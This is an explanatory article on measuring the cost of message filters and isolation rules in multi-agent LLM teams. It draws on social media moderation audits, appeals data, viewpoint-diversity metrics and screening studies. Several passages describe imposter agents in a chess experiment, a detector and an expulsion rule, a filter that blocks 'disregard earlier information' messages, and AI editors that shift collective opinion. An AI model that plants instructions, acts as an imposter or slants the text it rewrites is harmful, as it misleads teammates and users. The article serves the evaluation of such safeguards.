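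How much protecting dissenters lowers a group's score therefore depends on the kind of protection. Keeping a lone agent's answer on record has almost no effect, because the majority outvotes it. Letting the agent argue its case lowered scores on the moral questions by up to 12 points when the agent was wrong. Adopting its answer every time would have lowered the score by about 19 points, by He and colleagues' count.

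### Measuring survival

A filter's effect on right dissenters calls for a measure of its own. The survival rate starts from all runs in which some agent first gave the right answer while more agents gave the same wrong one. It is the share of those runs in which the right answer still reached the final decision stage:

survival rate = runs in which the right answer reached the final stage / runs that began with a minority-correct answer

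The experimenter calculates this rate with and without the filter, and the difference is the filter's effect. "Reached the final stage" means that the right answer was available to whatever makes the decision (a vote, a judge or a person), even if it didn't win. For example, if a filter blocks the finder's message but the finder still votes "no", the answer reaches the final stage. The answer doesn't reach that stage if the filter rewrites "7 tonnes" as "12 tonnes" and also takes away the finder's vote.

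Suppose that in 100 of 1,000 clean runs, only a minority of agents start with the correct answer. That answer reaches the final stage in 60 of the 100 runs without a filter and in 35 with one, so the filter lowers its survival rate from 60% to 35%. But if the correct answer wins the vote in 10 of the 100 runs either way, accuracy on these runs doesn't change.

Both conditions should start from the same stored first-round answers, so that they include the same cases in which a minority of agents is right. Zhang and colleagues used stored answers in this way to compare methods of combining them. It also helps to calculate the survival rate of wrong minority answers, because a filter is useful if it removes most wrong answers and few right ones, but only suppresses disagreement if it removes both at the same rate.

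The measure requires many questions because correct minorities are uncommon, appearing on only 16 of 291 programs in Shu's data. At that rate, detecting a fall in survival from 60% to 50% would take about 7,000 programs, enough to yield about 390 such cases in each condition. Starting both conditions from the same answers should reduce the number of questions needed, as should choosing questions that divide agents more often. The lone agent was right on 54 of He and colleagues' 253 questions from CommonsenseQA, a common-sense benchmark.

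No published study appears to have measured this survival rate for a filter that deletes messages or a rule that isolates agents. The closest is a chess experiment in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026). Four agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro chose each move together from four candidates by analysing them, making recommendations and then voting. In some games, a separate detector estimated how likely each agent was to be an imposter, and the other agents saw these estimates before they voted. The detector only informed the agents and deleted nothing.

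In games without an imposter, agents that had recommended the best move against the majority switched to the majority's choice in 30.8% of cases without the detector's report and in 84.6% with it. Wrong majorities corrected themselves at the vote in 5.9% of cases without the report and in 1.7% with it. The team still chose the best move about equally often, 69.1% of the time without the report and 69.6% with it. The report therefore did no harm as measured by the share of best moves, even though it led most agents that were right against the majority to abandon their answer.

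The report seems to have worked as social pressure. Some agents took the news that no teammate looked suspicious as proof that the majority was right. The team's median advantage at the end of a game was also smaller with the report, at about one pawn instead of two. But each condition had only 20 games, and the percentages for dissenters who were right may be based on as few as 13 cases each.

Le Mercier and colleagues also tested an isolation rule, which expelled any agent that the detector considered more likely than not to be an imposter. Against the strongest imposters, the rule turned a median disadvantage of almost three pawns into an advantage of more than two and a half. They ran it only in games with an imposter, and their figures on dissenters cover only the reports. The rule could also be run in games without an imposter to count how many dissenters it expels when they are right.

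## What audits of social media removals measure

Researchers who study lost speech on social media audit the posts that were removed, because they cannot rerun a month of Facebook without moderators the way an experimenter can rerun a team of agents without a filter. They copy posts soon after publication, check later which ones are missing, and have experts judge the missing posts against a written standard. Because the experts see only removed posts, the audit directly measures the false-discovery share (the share of removed posts that were harmless). Calculating the false-positive rate (the share of harmless posts that were removed) also requires an estimate of how many harmless posts stayed up.

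### Comments that disappeared

*Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* is a 2024 audit by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. It followed 60 Facebook pages and YouTube channels belonging to media outlets, politicians and parties, 20 each in France, Germany and Sweden. For two weeks per country in June and July 2023, its software copied the comments under recent posts, every ten minutes on Facebook and every eight on YouTube. Neither platform lists deleted comments, so the audit counted a comment as deleted if it appeared in one copy but not in a later one. It therefore missed any comment that an automatic filter caught before the first copy.

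The software collected 1,276,731 comments, of which 43,497, or 3.4%, disappeared. Legal experts then judged a random 1,000 deleted comments per platform for France and Germany, and all 1,624 for Sweden. They applied each country's criminal law on speech such as threats, defamation and incitement. Depending on the country and platform, between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments were legal.

| Pages or channels | Comments collected | Share that disappeared | Legal share of deleted comments | Deleted share of legal comments |
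|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Facebook | 353,378 | 0.58% | 99.7% | 0.6% |
| German YouTube | 201,349 | 11.46% | 98.9% | 11.3% |
| French Facebook | 353,366 | 1.19% | 92.1% | 1.1% |
| French YouTube | 173,516 | 7.23% | 87.5% | 6.4% |
| Swedish Facebook | 175,217 | 0.46% | 94.6% | 0.4% |
| Swedish YouTube | 19,905 | 4.07% | 94.6% | 3.9% |

The Future of Free Speech concludes that deleting legal content may be a bigger problem than leaving illegal content up. It bases this on the fourth column, the false-discovery share if we treat every legal comment as harmless. The platforms rank quite differently on the corresponding false-positive rate, shown in the last column. German Facebook pages had the highest false-discovery share but lost fewer than 6 in every 1,000 legal comments. A legal comment was about eleven times as likely to disappear from a French YouTube channel, even though those channels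 had the lowest false-discovery share.

The figures in the last column come from the published counts and assume that every comment left up was legal, which nobody checked. The assumption makes little difference for German Facebook, because the rate would stay below 0.6% unless more than 10,000 of the comments left up were illegal, and the experts found only three illegal comments among the 1,000 deleted ones they read.

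Those three comments also show that a high false-discovery share reveals little about the quality of moderation. If 0.3% of all comments on the German pages were illegal, about 99.7% of comments deleted at random would be legal. Fairly careful moderation would produce the same figure on pages where almost nobody posts anything illegal. To tell these cases apart, the auditors would have needed a sample of the comments that were not deleted.

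For the same reason, the higher share of illegal comments in France doesn't show that French moderators chose better. Near the end of the French collection period, police killed a 17-year-old, Nahel Merzouk, and riots followed. Arguments about these events may have produced more illegal comments to delete.

The think tank The Future of Free Speech suggests that Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which threatened large platforms with fines if they systematically failed to remove illegal content, pushed them to delete too much. The YouTube figures fit that explanation, but the Facebook figures don't fit it well, because the German pages lost comments at about half the rate of the French ones even though the law covered both platforms. The think tank says its data can't establish the link.

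Its data also can't show who deleted a comment. It may have been the platform, the page's owner, or the commenter, perhaps because of a typing error. The 11% on German YouTube is therefore an upper limit on the share of collected comments that moderators removed, and the real figure could be much lower. Anyone measuring a team of agents can avoid this problem by logging which filter or rule removed each message.

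### Illegal, forbidden or merely unwanted

Many of the legal comments that are deleted are no loss to anybody. On Swedish Facebook, 29.5% of deleted comments were spam, and one deleted comment was a stranger's unsolicited offer of friendship. On Swedish YouTube channels, 18.7% of the deleted comments attacked people for characteristics such as religion or ethnicity without breaking Swedish law.

General expressions of opinion, the study's term for comments with no attack and no advertising, were the largest group in all six samples, at 56% to 83%. If we count only these as wrongly deleted, the loss on German YouTube channels falls from 11.3% of legal comments to a little over 9%, so most of the loss remains under this stricter definition of a harmless comment. Some of these comments may still have broken a page's own rules. Ten of the 60 pages and channels required comments to be relevant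 to the post, and the reviewers couldn't see what a deleted reply was responding to.

The larger difficulty is that moderators mostly don't apply criminal law. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026), platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms and conditions. (The Digital Services Act is the EU law that obliges platforms to explain such decisions and lets users contest them.) Auditing removals against criminal law is a fair way to study free expression, but it doesn't measure how often moderators misapplied the rules they were using. The Future of Free Speech, which describes free speech advocacy as part of its work, chose a standard that suits that aim. This is a reason to use the word "over-removal" carefully, but not to distrust the counts.

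Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, measures its mistakes against its own rules. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), reviewers label samples of removed items as violating the rules or not. Sometimes a second person repeats the labelling, and a third settles disagreements. Precision is the share of removals that were correct, and the false-discovery share is the rest. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision as around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

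Here too, the error rate differs greatly depending on whether mistakes are counted as a share of removals or of all posts. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one in ten removals that quarter was a mistake, but mistaken removals made up less than one in 1,000 of all items posted. A critic could accurately quote the first figure and the company the second.

Meta's method has the opposite weakness to that of the German, French and Swedish audit. It counts every removal that follows a rule as correct, even if the rule is too strict. The bridge team's filter could also have too strict a rule, such as a written policy of blocking any message that tells agents to disregard earlier information. Reviewers who judged the blocked correction notice by that policy would record a correct block, while reviewers who asked whether the notice was harmful would record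 a false positive.

### Sending baseless complaints

In both designs, experts are left to argue about borderline cases. Researchers can avoid that by creating a case whose right answer they already know. They post something plainly lawful, file a false complaint about it and see whether the company removes it. Daphne Keller, a lawyer who used to handle removals at Google, lists several such experiments in a catalogue of over-removal studies for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society.

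In 2004, the Dutch group Bits of Freedom opened accounts with ten internet providers and posted a famous nineteenth-century political essay that anybody was free to copy. It then wrote to the providers under different contact details, claiming that the essay infringed copyright. Seven of the ten removed it. With only ten providers, the result is compatible with a true removal rate between about 35% and 93%, but it shows that checking complaints was far from universal.

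A smaller test by researchers at Oxford suggests that the complaint procedure matters. They complained about a passage on the freedom of the press from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. A British provider removed it without question, while an American one first asked the complainant for the formal declarations that US copyright law requires, including one under penalty of perjury. In India, Rishabh Dara sent companies increasingly unreasonable removal requests and found that some removed even material the requests hadn't mentioned.

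These experiments measure how likely a company is to give in to a baseless complaint. The number of lawful posts removed also depends on how often people send such complaints. In *Facts and Where to Find Them*, Keller and Leerssen describe the most thorough attempt to measure this, a 2016 study by Jennifer Urban and two colleagues of copyright notices affecting some 4,000 web addresses in Google's search results. Urban's team judged the legal claim questionable in 28% of these notices. In 4.2%, the notice clearly targeted the wrong material. For example, the singer Usher asked Google to remove a film of Edgar Allan Poe's *The Fall of the House of Usher*.

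For image search, the share of questionable notices was 38% or 70%, depending on whether the researchers counted the many complaints from a single person. An average over complaints can therefore reflect one frequent sender more than the system as a whole. A questionable notice also may not lead to a wrongful removal, since Google may refuse the request or the claim may be valid. Critics also disputed some of the researchers' judgements.

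The design is easy to apply to agents that can report each other as suspicious. An experimenter could have one agent falsely accuse an honest one and count how often the isolation rule isolates the accused agent. A clean run in which no agent makes a false accusation wouldn't reveal this weakness.

### What appeals can and can't reveal

Unlike test complaints, which involve invented cases, appeals give a second opinion on real ones. Platforms have to handle appeals anyway, so there is plenty of data. The European Commission reports that users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own procedures in the two years since the Digital Services Act began to apply, and that platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million.

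The 30% is a share of appealed decisions only. People who know that they posted spam have little reason to appeal, which makes the reversal rate higher than the error rate among all removals. But many people whose harmless posts disappeared don't appeal either, and their cases are missing from the count of reversals. Suppose a share a of all removals leads to an appeal and a share r of those appeals succeeds. If every appeal ends with the right decision, the share of all removals that were wrong must lie between

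a × r and a × r + (1 − a)

The lower limit assumes that all uncontested removals were right, and the upper limit assumes that they were all wrong. In a French culture ministry survey included in Keller's catalogue, 58% of people who had had an upload blocked had challenged the latest block, and 56% of those challenges had succeeded. So at least 32% of these blocks were wrong, and possibly as many as 74%. The 56% reversal rate lies between these limits, but nothing in the survey makes it the best estimate.

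With fewer appeals, the limits on the error rate are too wide to be useful. Keller and Leerssen cite figures from the American film industry, whose companies had complained about more than 25 million web addresses and received eight objections, which is compatible with almost any error rate. In a survey of 1,296 people by Jon Penney, also in Keller's catalogue, only 34% said they would contest a removal they believed was mistaken. People may misjudge what they would do, but there is clearly no reason to assume that those who don't appeal agree with the removal.

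Across the EU, appeals probably cover a small part of all decisions. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 630 million moderation actions by eight large platforms in the second half of 2025. At that pace, two years would bring about 2.5 billion, so the 50 million reversals the Commission reported would amount to roughly 2%. The comparison is crude because the Commission's figure isn't limited to those eight platforms. Trujillo and colleagues also found problems in all eight platforms' transparency reports, and YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

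Users who lose an appeal, or don't want to rely on the platform's own verdict, can turn to an independent dispute body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes one such body's work from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre judges whether a platform followed its own policies, with reference to human rights. It decided nearly 1,800 disputes about removed content, but in about two thirds of them the platform never sent the content, so the user won by default. In the nearly 600 cases it could review, the centre overturned 52% of the removals.

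Across all types of dispute, the centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it reviewed. If we add the 7,378 default decisions, users won 88% of the time. The higher figure reflects platforms' failure to send files more than their judgement. Another dispute body, User Rights, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, according to the DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Differences between such bodies may come from the cases people bring to them as much as from how the platforms behave.

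Selection can also explain how Meta's figures and the centre's can both be roughly right. The centre overturned 55% of the 341 Facebook removals it reviewed, while Meta counts about 9% of its removals as mistakes. Facebook removed 23.8 million posts in the EU in the first half of 2025, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Almost half of those were spam, and spammers rarely go to arbitration. The 341 disputes are fewer than one in 50,000 of the removals in a typical half-year, and they are probably the ones where the user had a good argument.

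High reversal rates don't establish that a platform is overcautious. Appeals Centre Europe also hears complaints about content that platforms left up, and it disagreed with the platforms even more often there, in 63% of the cases it reviewed. On hate speech, it overturned 45% of removals and 70% of decisions to leave content up. These figures cover only decisions that somebody disputed, so they can show that platforms make mistakes in both directions but not whether platforms should remove more or less.

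A developer can better estimate how often a filter wrongly blocks agents' messages by reviewing a random sample of all blocked messages than by reviewing only the blocks that agents contest. Agents trained or instructed to accept a block and carry on would contest very few.

### How an average hides unequal losses

Appeals can also make unequal treatment hard to see. In Penney's survey, women were less willing than men to contest a mistaken removal, and so were people with strong privacy concerns. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts by each of two groups. One group appeals 40% of the removals and the other 20%, and every appeal succeeds. The platform then reverses 400 removals for the first group and 200 for the second. The second group seems to suffer half as many mistakes, although the platform wrongly removed the same number of posts from each.

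An average over all posts has a different weakness, in that it can hide a small group's removal rate. In the German YouTube data, 11.46% of comments disappeared overall, with 11.77% disappearing on media channels and 5.68% on politicians' channels. The average is close to the media figure because about 95% of the comments were on media channels. Here the smaller group lost less than the average, but a small group that lost far more would be just as hard to notice.

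Suppose 5% of harmless comments are in a dialect that a filter handles badly. The filter flags 10% of those comments and 0.5% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate is just under 1%, which most developers would accept, but about half of the false positives are comments in the dialect. Halving the filter's mistakes on the other comments would cut the overall rate by about a quarter without helping speakers of the dialect.

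The type of rule matters as well as the type of user. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) warns against applying one precision figure to every category, because Meta removes hundreds of millions of spam items a quarter on Facebook and fewer than ten million for violence and incitement. In the EU figures for the first half of 2025, automated systems made 99% of the spam removals but 11% of those for violence and incitement, so there is little reason to expect the two categories to have the same error rate.

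The average precision in those EU figures could also hide much higher error rates for some kinds of post. If overall precision was 91% and the spam removals were 99% correct, then about 16% of all other removals were mistakes. Removals for violence and incitement were so few, about 683,000, that even if half of them had been wrong, they would have lowered overall precision by only 1.4 percentage points. Yet those mistakes could include posts that report on violence or condemn it, which are among the posts people might least want to lose.

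A team of agents needs the same breakdown, because an average false-positive rate of 1% in the bridge team could hide a rate of 5% for the finder. Experimenters can count false positives separately for each role, for each kind of message and for agents that disagree with the majority. They then need to oversample small groups. A group that sends 5% of harmless messages would contribute about 50 to a random sample of 1,000. If a filter wrongly flags 5% of that group's harmless messages, about 8% of such samples would show no false positives for the group.

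Even a complete breakdown covers only posts that somebody wrote. In another study from Keller's catalogue, the owners of nearly 10,000 Twitter accounts posted 3.2% less after they received a copyright complaint. Counts of removals don't include the posts they held back, so measuring what a discussion loses this way requires examining the discussion that remains.

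## How removal changes the range of viewpoints

Even a filter that never makes a mistake can narrow a discussion. Suppose a town's online forum has 900 posts about road repairs, 9 of them abusive, and 100 posts about police violence, 30 of them abusive. A perfect filter removes the 39 abusive posts, and an audit of its removals would find no false positives. But posts about police violence fall from 10% of the forum to about 7%, and any argument that people made only in abusive posts is gone.

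Removing abusive posts narrows the range of viewpoints unless abuse is unrelated to topic, as Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2026) point out in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*. Similarly, if attackers hide their instructions mainly in one kind of source, such as user forums, a team of agents can lose most of that source. To measure the loss, a researcher has to compare the whole discussion before and after the removal.

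### Tweets as points in space

Habibi and colleagues made this comparison for American politics on Twitter. They started with 432,882 accounts that other researchers had found by drawing user numbers at random, and collected about 400 million tweets from 2014 to early 2022. They used a classifier to pick out the political tweets, then drew 5 million of these at random.

Google's Perspective tool then gave each tweet a toxicity score between 0 and 1, which is roughly the share of readers who would call it toxic. The researchers deleted every tweet above a threshold, which they lowered step by step to 0.5. At 0.5, they were deleting about 10% of the tweets. As a baseline, they also deleted the same number of tweets at random.

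The study compared the remaining tweets with the original 5 million using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts in a space where similar meanings lie close together. Two sentences that report a chief executive's resignation in different words are close to each other, while a sentence about a possum that stole a hamburger is far from both. BERTweet, a language model trained on tweets, turned each tweet into 768 numbers. The original tweets form a cloud of points in this space, and deleting some of them can move the cloud's centre or change its shape.

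Simpler measures, such as topic shares and average similarity, can miss a change in the range of viewpoints. If each political side wrote half of the tweets on every topic, deleting one side would leave every topic's share the same. When Habibi and colleagues deleted toxic tweets, the average similarity between pairs of tweets hardly changed, because the tweets they left alone account for most of the average.

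### The Bhattacharyya distance

Habibi and colleagues summarise the change in the cloud with the Bhattacharyya distance, a standard measure of how little two probability distributions overlap. For normal distributions (bell curves, in any number of dimensions), it is

D = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln [det Σ / √(det Σ₁ × det Σ₂)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average embeddings before and after removal. Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the corresponding covariance matrices, tables that record how widely the embeddings vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. Σ is their average. The first term measures how far the average embedding has moved relative to the spread of the embeddings. In the second term, det is the determinant, a single number that summarises the overall spread recorded in a covariance matrix. This term is zero if the spread stays the same in every direction and positive otherwise.

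The paper omits the logarithm from the second term, which would make the distance between two identical discussions 0.5. This must be a misprint, because the paper also gives the distance between identical distributions as zero, and its graphs start at zero.

In one dimension, the covariance matrix is just the variance, so the distance is easy to work out by hand. Suppose ten messages take positions on a scale: −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2. Their mean is 0 and their variance is 1.2. If a filter removes the two extreme messages, the mean is still 0, so the first term is zero, but the variance falls to 0.5. The average of the two variances is 0.85, and the distance is

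½ ln [0.85 / √(1.2 × 0.5)] ≈ 0.046

| Messages removed | New mean | New variance | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.046 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.375 | 0.73 | 0.033 |
| Two of the zeros | 0 | 1.50 | 0.003 |
| Average over all possible pairs | varies | varies | 0.008 |

Removing both extremes gives the largest distance of any pair, although the average opinion doesn't change. The third row shows that the distance also rises when a discussion becomes more spread out, so a large distance doesn't by itself mean that viewpoints were lost. The last row is the random-removal baseline. With only ten messages it is well above zero, and a filter's effect has to be judged against it.

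### What the toxic tweets took with them

With 5 million tweets, random removal left the distance at practically zero, however many tweets Habibi and colleagues deleted. Removing toxic tweets raised it steadily as the threshold fell. A threshold of 0.8, which is a common choice, removed 3% of the tweets and produced a distance of about 0.07. (The paper's text says 0.7, but its graphs show a tenth of that.)

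A distance of 0.07 is hard to interpret on its own, so the researchers compared it with the effects of other deletions. They sorted the tweets into 67 topics and deleted whole topics at random. Deleting four topics removed twice as many tweets as the 0.8 threshold did but changed the cloud by about the same amount. They also deleted the tweets furthest from the centre of the cloud, which causes nearly the largest distortion possible for a given number of tweets. Toxicity filtering caused about 20% as much distortion.

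The filter didn't remove any topic completely, so the comparison with deleting four topics makes its effect sound more drastic than it was. Even the most affected topic, insults against politicians, lost only about a tenth of its tweets at the 0.8 threshold. Tweets about racism and Donald Trump came next, and those about the police and the Black Lives Matter movement were also among the most affected.

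About 96% of the distance came from the second term, the change in spread, and 4% from movement of the centre. The determinant fell, so the discussion became narrower overall. Habibi and colleagues conclude that the filter tends to remove outliers, positions that people express less often.

The change looks more complicated in their graphs. Even at the strictest threshold, the natural logarithm of the determinant fell by less than 4. If that fall were spread evenly over 768 dimensions, each would lose about half a percent of its variance, and the distance would be only about 0.001. They measured about 0.2, so the discussion must have narrowed considerably in some directions and probably widened a little in others. "Lost spread" fairly describes the overall change but not every part of the discussion.

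Much of the distortion Habibi and colleagues measured must come from losing what the toxic tweets were about, rather than just their swear words. They tested this in several ways. When they left out the whole insults topic, the results barely changed. They also identified the directions in which toxic tweets differ from politer versions of the same tweets, and removed those directions from the embeddings. Deleting the toxic tweets still distorted the cloud, though somewhat less. In the most direct test, they replaced every toxic tweet with a polite version and then deleted the polite versions, which again distorted the cloud substantially.

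The pattern held with three other embedding models, two other toxicity tools, and German and Italian tweets. It also held when the researchers gave more weight to tweets shared more often.

### Rewriting compared with deletion

Habibi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, rewrite every tweet with a toxicity score above 0.5. They told it to make each tweet less toxic with as few changes as possible. The average score fell from 0.71 to 0.26. They then compared the original discussion with a version where the polite rewrites replaced the toxic tweets.

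Rewriting distorted the discussion less than deletion did, but the benefit varied by topic. For each topic, the researchers divided the distance after deletion by the distance after rewriting, using the 0.8 toxicity threshold. The ratios ranged from roughly 0.8, where rewriting causes a quarter more distortion than deletion, to roughly 1.6, where it causes a little under 40% less. The benefit was smallest in topics where toxic language was most common. It grew as the threshold fell, because milder tweets tend to include an argument worth keeping, while the most toxic ones often contain only an insult.

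The rewritten tweets had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the originals, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Pairs of tweets in the sample averaged about 0.7, so 0.97 is less close to perfect than it sounds. One of the paper's examples shows how much a rewrite can lose. The original tweet accuses the prophet Muhammad of several crimes, and the polite version says only that people have described him in various ways, some of them controversial. In another example, the original proposes putting several minorities on an island together, and the rewrite keeps the proposal but gives the groups more respectful names.

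A rewriting model can also push a discussion in one direction. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *How AI editing of posts can shift collective opinion on social networks*, tested several families of language models as editors of posts on contested topics. For example, the models nudged texts towards gun control and away from atheism. In a mathematical model of how opinions spread, these small shifts built up from user to user and moved the opinion of the whole network.

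This is a serious concern for teams of agents, where one model may rewrite every suspect message. In the AcMAS experiments, correction preserved far more task performance than isolation, but those experiments scored completed tasks and right answers. A team could keep its score even if the rewriting model shifted every unusual argument towards the view it tends to express. An experimenter can detect this by checking whether the rewritten messages differ from the originals in a consistent direction, which the first term of the distance would measure.

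### How people respond to removal

Habibi and colleagues deleted tweets from a finished record, so they could not measure how users react to removal. Stalinski's *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* describes a field experiment in which a browser extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Users whose feeds contained less toxic content spent less time on those platforms and more on others, and their own posts became less toxic. Some of them may have expressed the same opinions more politely, in which case deleting old tweets overstates the lasting loss of viewpoints, though it understates that loss if others stopped posting.

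Some evidence indicates that real moderation does less damage than the simulation suggests. Bocconi University's *moderating without censuring* describes a study of Germany's Network Enforcement Act that found no major disruption of political discourse, although long-term self-censorship remains an open question. The two results are compatible. The simulation measures the effect of an additional filter, because its tweets had already passed Twitter's own moderation, and the German law may have led to fewer or different removals.

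Agents can react too, for instance by rephrasing a blocked message. Deleting messages from a stored transcript therefore measures only the immediate loss. To include the reactions, the experimenter has to run the team with the filter on.

### From millions of tweets to one transcript

A team of agents may exchange only a few hundred messages, which is far too few for the method as it stands. The method uses a covariance matrix in 768 dimensions, which has 295,296 separate entries to estimate. With 768 messages or fewer, the determinant of this matrix is always zero, and the second term of the distance becomes zero divided by zero.

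The usual remedy is to compress the embeddings to fewer dimensions, but this creates another difficulty. If the embeddings are roughly normal, removing k of n messages at random produces an average distance of about

k × d(d + 3) / [16 × n(n − k)]

where d is the number of dimensions. For 5 million tweets with 3% removed, this is about 0.0002, which agrees with the flat baseline that Habibi and colleagues found. For a transcript of 300 messages with nine removed, it is about 0.0008 in ten dimensions and close to 0.02 in fifty.

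Compression to ten dimensions also shrinks the real effect, so it is less safe than it looks. If the distance of 0.07 on Twitter were spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, ten of them would account for only 0.0009. On a single transcript, a filter that narrowed the discussion as much as the Twitter filter did would be indistinguishable from random deletion.

Pooling a hundred runs on the same question would yield 30,000 messages and, by the formula, lower the random effect in ten dimensions to less than 0.00001. The real gain would be smaller because messages from the same run tend to resemble each other. Repeating the random removal many times and measuring the resulting distances is safer than relying on the formula.

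The assumption of a normal distribution is also riskier for agents. Habibi and colleagues tested it on 50,000 tweets and found no departure from normality, but the test used 768 dimensions and returned a p-value of 1, which suggests that it could hardly have detected one. Agents that answer a yes-or-no question may split into two camps with none in between. Ten messages divided equally between −1.1 and 1.1 have nearly the same mean and variance as the ten in the worked example, so the distance between the two discussions is almost zero, even though they have no position in common.

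For a short transcript, counting positions is often better. When the bridge team considers the six-tonne truck, the unfiltered discussion contains three positions: the limit is 12 tonnes, the limit is 7 tonnes, and a weight limit is the wrong way to think about this bridge. When the filter blocks the correction notice, only the first remains. People, or a language model whose work people check, can list the positions in unfiltered runs and record which still appear with the filter on.

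### Counting distinct ideas among agents

The Vendi score does something similar without a list of positions. It estimates the effective number of different ideas in a set of texts. The researcher first measures the similarity of every pair of texts, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and arranges the results in a square table. Dividing the table by the number of texts and calculating its eigenvalues gives a set of weights λᵢ that add up to 1, roughly one weight for each separate idea. The score is

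exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where Σ now stands for a sum. Five identical messages score 1, and five completely unrelated ones score 5. If four agents write the same thing and the finder writes something unrelated, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the score is about 1.65. Blocking the finder's message reduces it to 1. Blocking one of the four identical messages instead raises it to about 1.75, because the finder's idea then makes up a larger share of the discussion.

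Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used the Vendi score to measure the diversity of more than 10,000 research proposals written by groups of agents. Each group discussed a topic over several rounds and produced a single proposal. The researchers ran 50 separate sessions on each of 20 topics for every type of group. When five experts compared pairs of proposal sets for diversity, the score matched their judgments 87% of the time.

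Giving agents different specialities does not guarantee different ideas. Groups of agents in the role of experts from different fields scored only 4.65 for diversity of ideas, while groups in the role of junior researchers scored 8.08. The experts' proposals received slightly higher marks for quality, 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88, but a language model gave those marks.

Adding agents didn't increase variety much either. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. A team of seven similar agents could probably lose one without losing much variety.

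Some results suggest that less communication can increase diversity. Groups whose agents wrote down their ideas before seeing anyone else's began with the most varied ideas, and groups that split into smaller circles kept up more critical discussion in the later rounds. With one model, o1-mini, splitting up appeared to reduce diversity, though that comparison also involved agents with different roles. None of these groups had a filter or an isolation rule. If the pattern carries over to groups that do, a short quarantine early in a discussion might preserve an agent's independent view, provided that the others receive its ideas afterwards, which permanent isolation would prevent.

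Counting distinct words can overstate the range of viewpoints, because agents can repeat the same ideas in different words. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) followed groups of three agents through open-ended simulations of about 1,000 rounds. The agents' vocabulary kept growing, but the range of meanings stayed limited. Since teams may stay within a narrow range even without a filter, the right comparison for a filtered run is an unfiltered run at the same stage.

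That study measured diversity both within each run and between runs, and a filter could affect the two differently. Suppose a team has six plausible approaches to a problem and normally discusses a random three in each run. If a filter always blocks the same three, every run may still contain three approaches, so diversity within runs stays the same. But the blocked three never appear in any run, so diversity between runs falls.

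### Variety without regard to truth

None of these measures reflects whether a lost idea was good. In the worked example, removing the message at position 2 would change the distance by the same amount whether it was the correction notice or a fabricated report. In the Twitter data, deleting a topic about Twitter itself, which made up 0.33% of the tweets, caused one of the largest distortions. The distortion was larger than from deleting the Trump topic, which made up 5%, presumably because the tweets about Twitter had such unusual wording.

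A filter can also change a message's meaning in an important way while barely changing the distance or the Vendi score. "The limit is 7 tonnes" and "The limit is 12 tonnes" differ by a single number, so their embeddings may be almost identical. But if a filter replaced the first with the second, a driver could take a ten-tonne truck onto a bridge with a 7-tonne limit.

Sometimes a filter is supposed to reduce diversity. If an attacker floods a discussion with ten different lies, removing them makes the discussion less varied but much better. Chen and colleagues likewise consider low diversity appropriate for questions with a definite answer, such as physics problems. Experimenters can label each position as correct, wrong or a matter of opinion before they look at what the filter removed, then report the losses for each group separately. For correct positions, this amounts to reporting the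 survival rate of minority-correct answers. Matters of opinion have no answer key, so the number of positions that disappeared may be the best measure available.

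## What medical screening studies measure about false alarms

Medical screening tests people without symptoms to find a disease early. It resembles message filtering because nearly everyone tested is healthy, the test is repeated many times, and an alarm leads to further steps. Screening researchers also have years of follow-up records on the people tested, which agent experiments usually lack.

Mammography, the X-ray examination for breast cancer, shows how common false alarms can be in a respected programme. According to figures cited by Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, American radiologists call back 12% of patients after a digital mammogram, and only 4.4% of those callbacks lead to a cancer diagnosis. More than 95% of the alarms are therefore false, compared with 85% in the example of 10,000 messages.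 (Radiologists say "recall" for a callback, which has nothing to do with the measure of the same name for filters.)

Diana Miglioretti, a leader of the research consortium that collected much of the American data, says a false positive does not mean the radiologist made a mistake. In her view, the first examination is meant to separate women who are unlikely to have cancer from those who need a closer look (Winstead, *Some Women Avoid Breast Cancer Screening After False-Positive Mammogram Results*). The same reasoning applies to a filter that sends suspect messages to a stronger check, but not to one that deletes them.

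### The chance of a false alarm over ten years

Ho and colleagues estimated how likely a woman is to have at least one false alarm in ten years of screening. They used 2,969,055 mammograms of 903,495 women aged 40 to 79, taken between 2005 and 2018 at 126 American facilities. Some facilities used digital mammography, which produces flat images, and others used tomosynthesis, which is newer and produces three-dimensional ones. They counted an alarm as false if the woman received no breast cancer diagnosis within a year of the examination and before her next screening.

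| At least one false alarm in ten years | Annual, tomosynthesis | Annual, digital | Two-yearly, tomosynthesis | Two-yearly, digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callback for more images | 49.6% | 56.3% | 35.7% | 38.1% |
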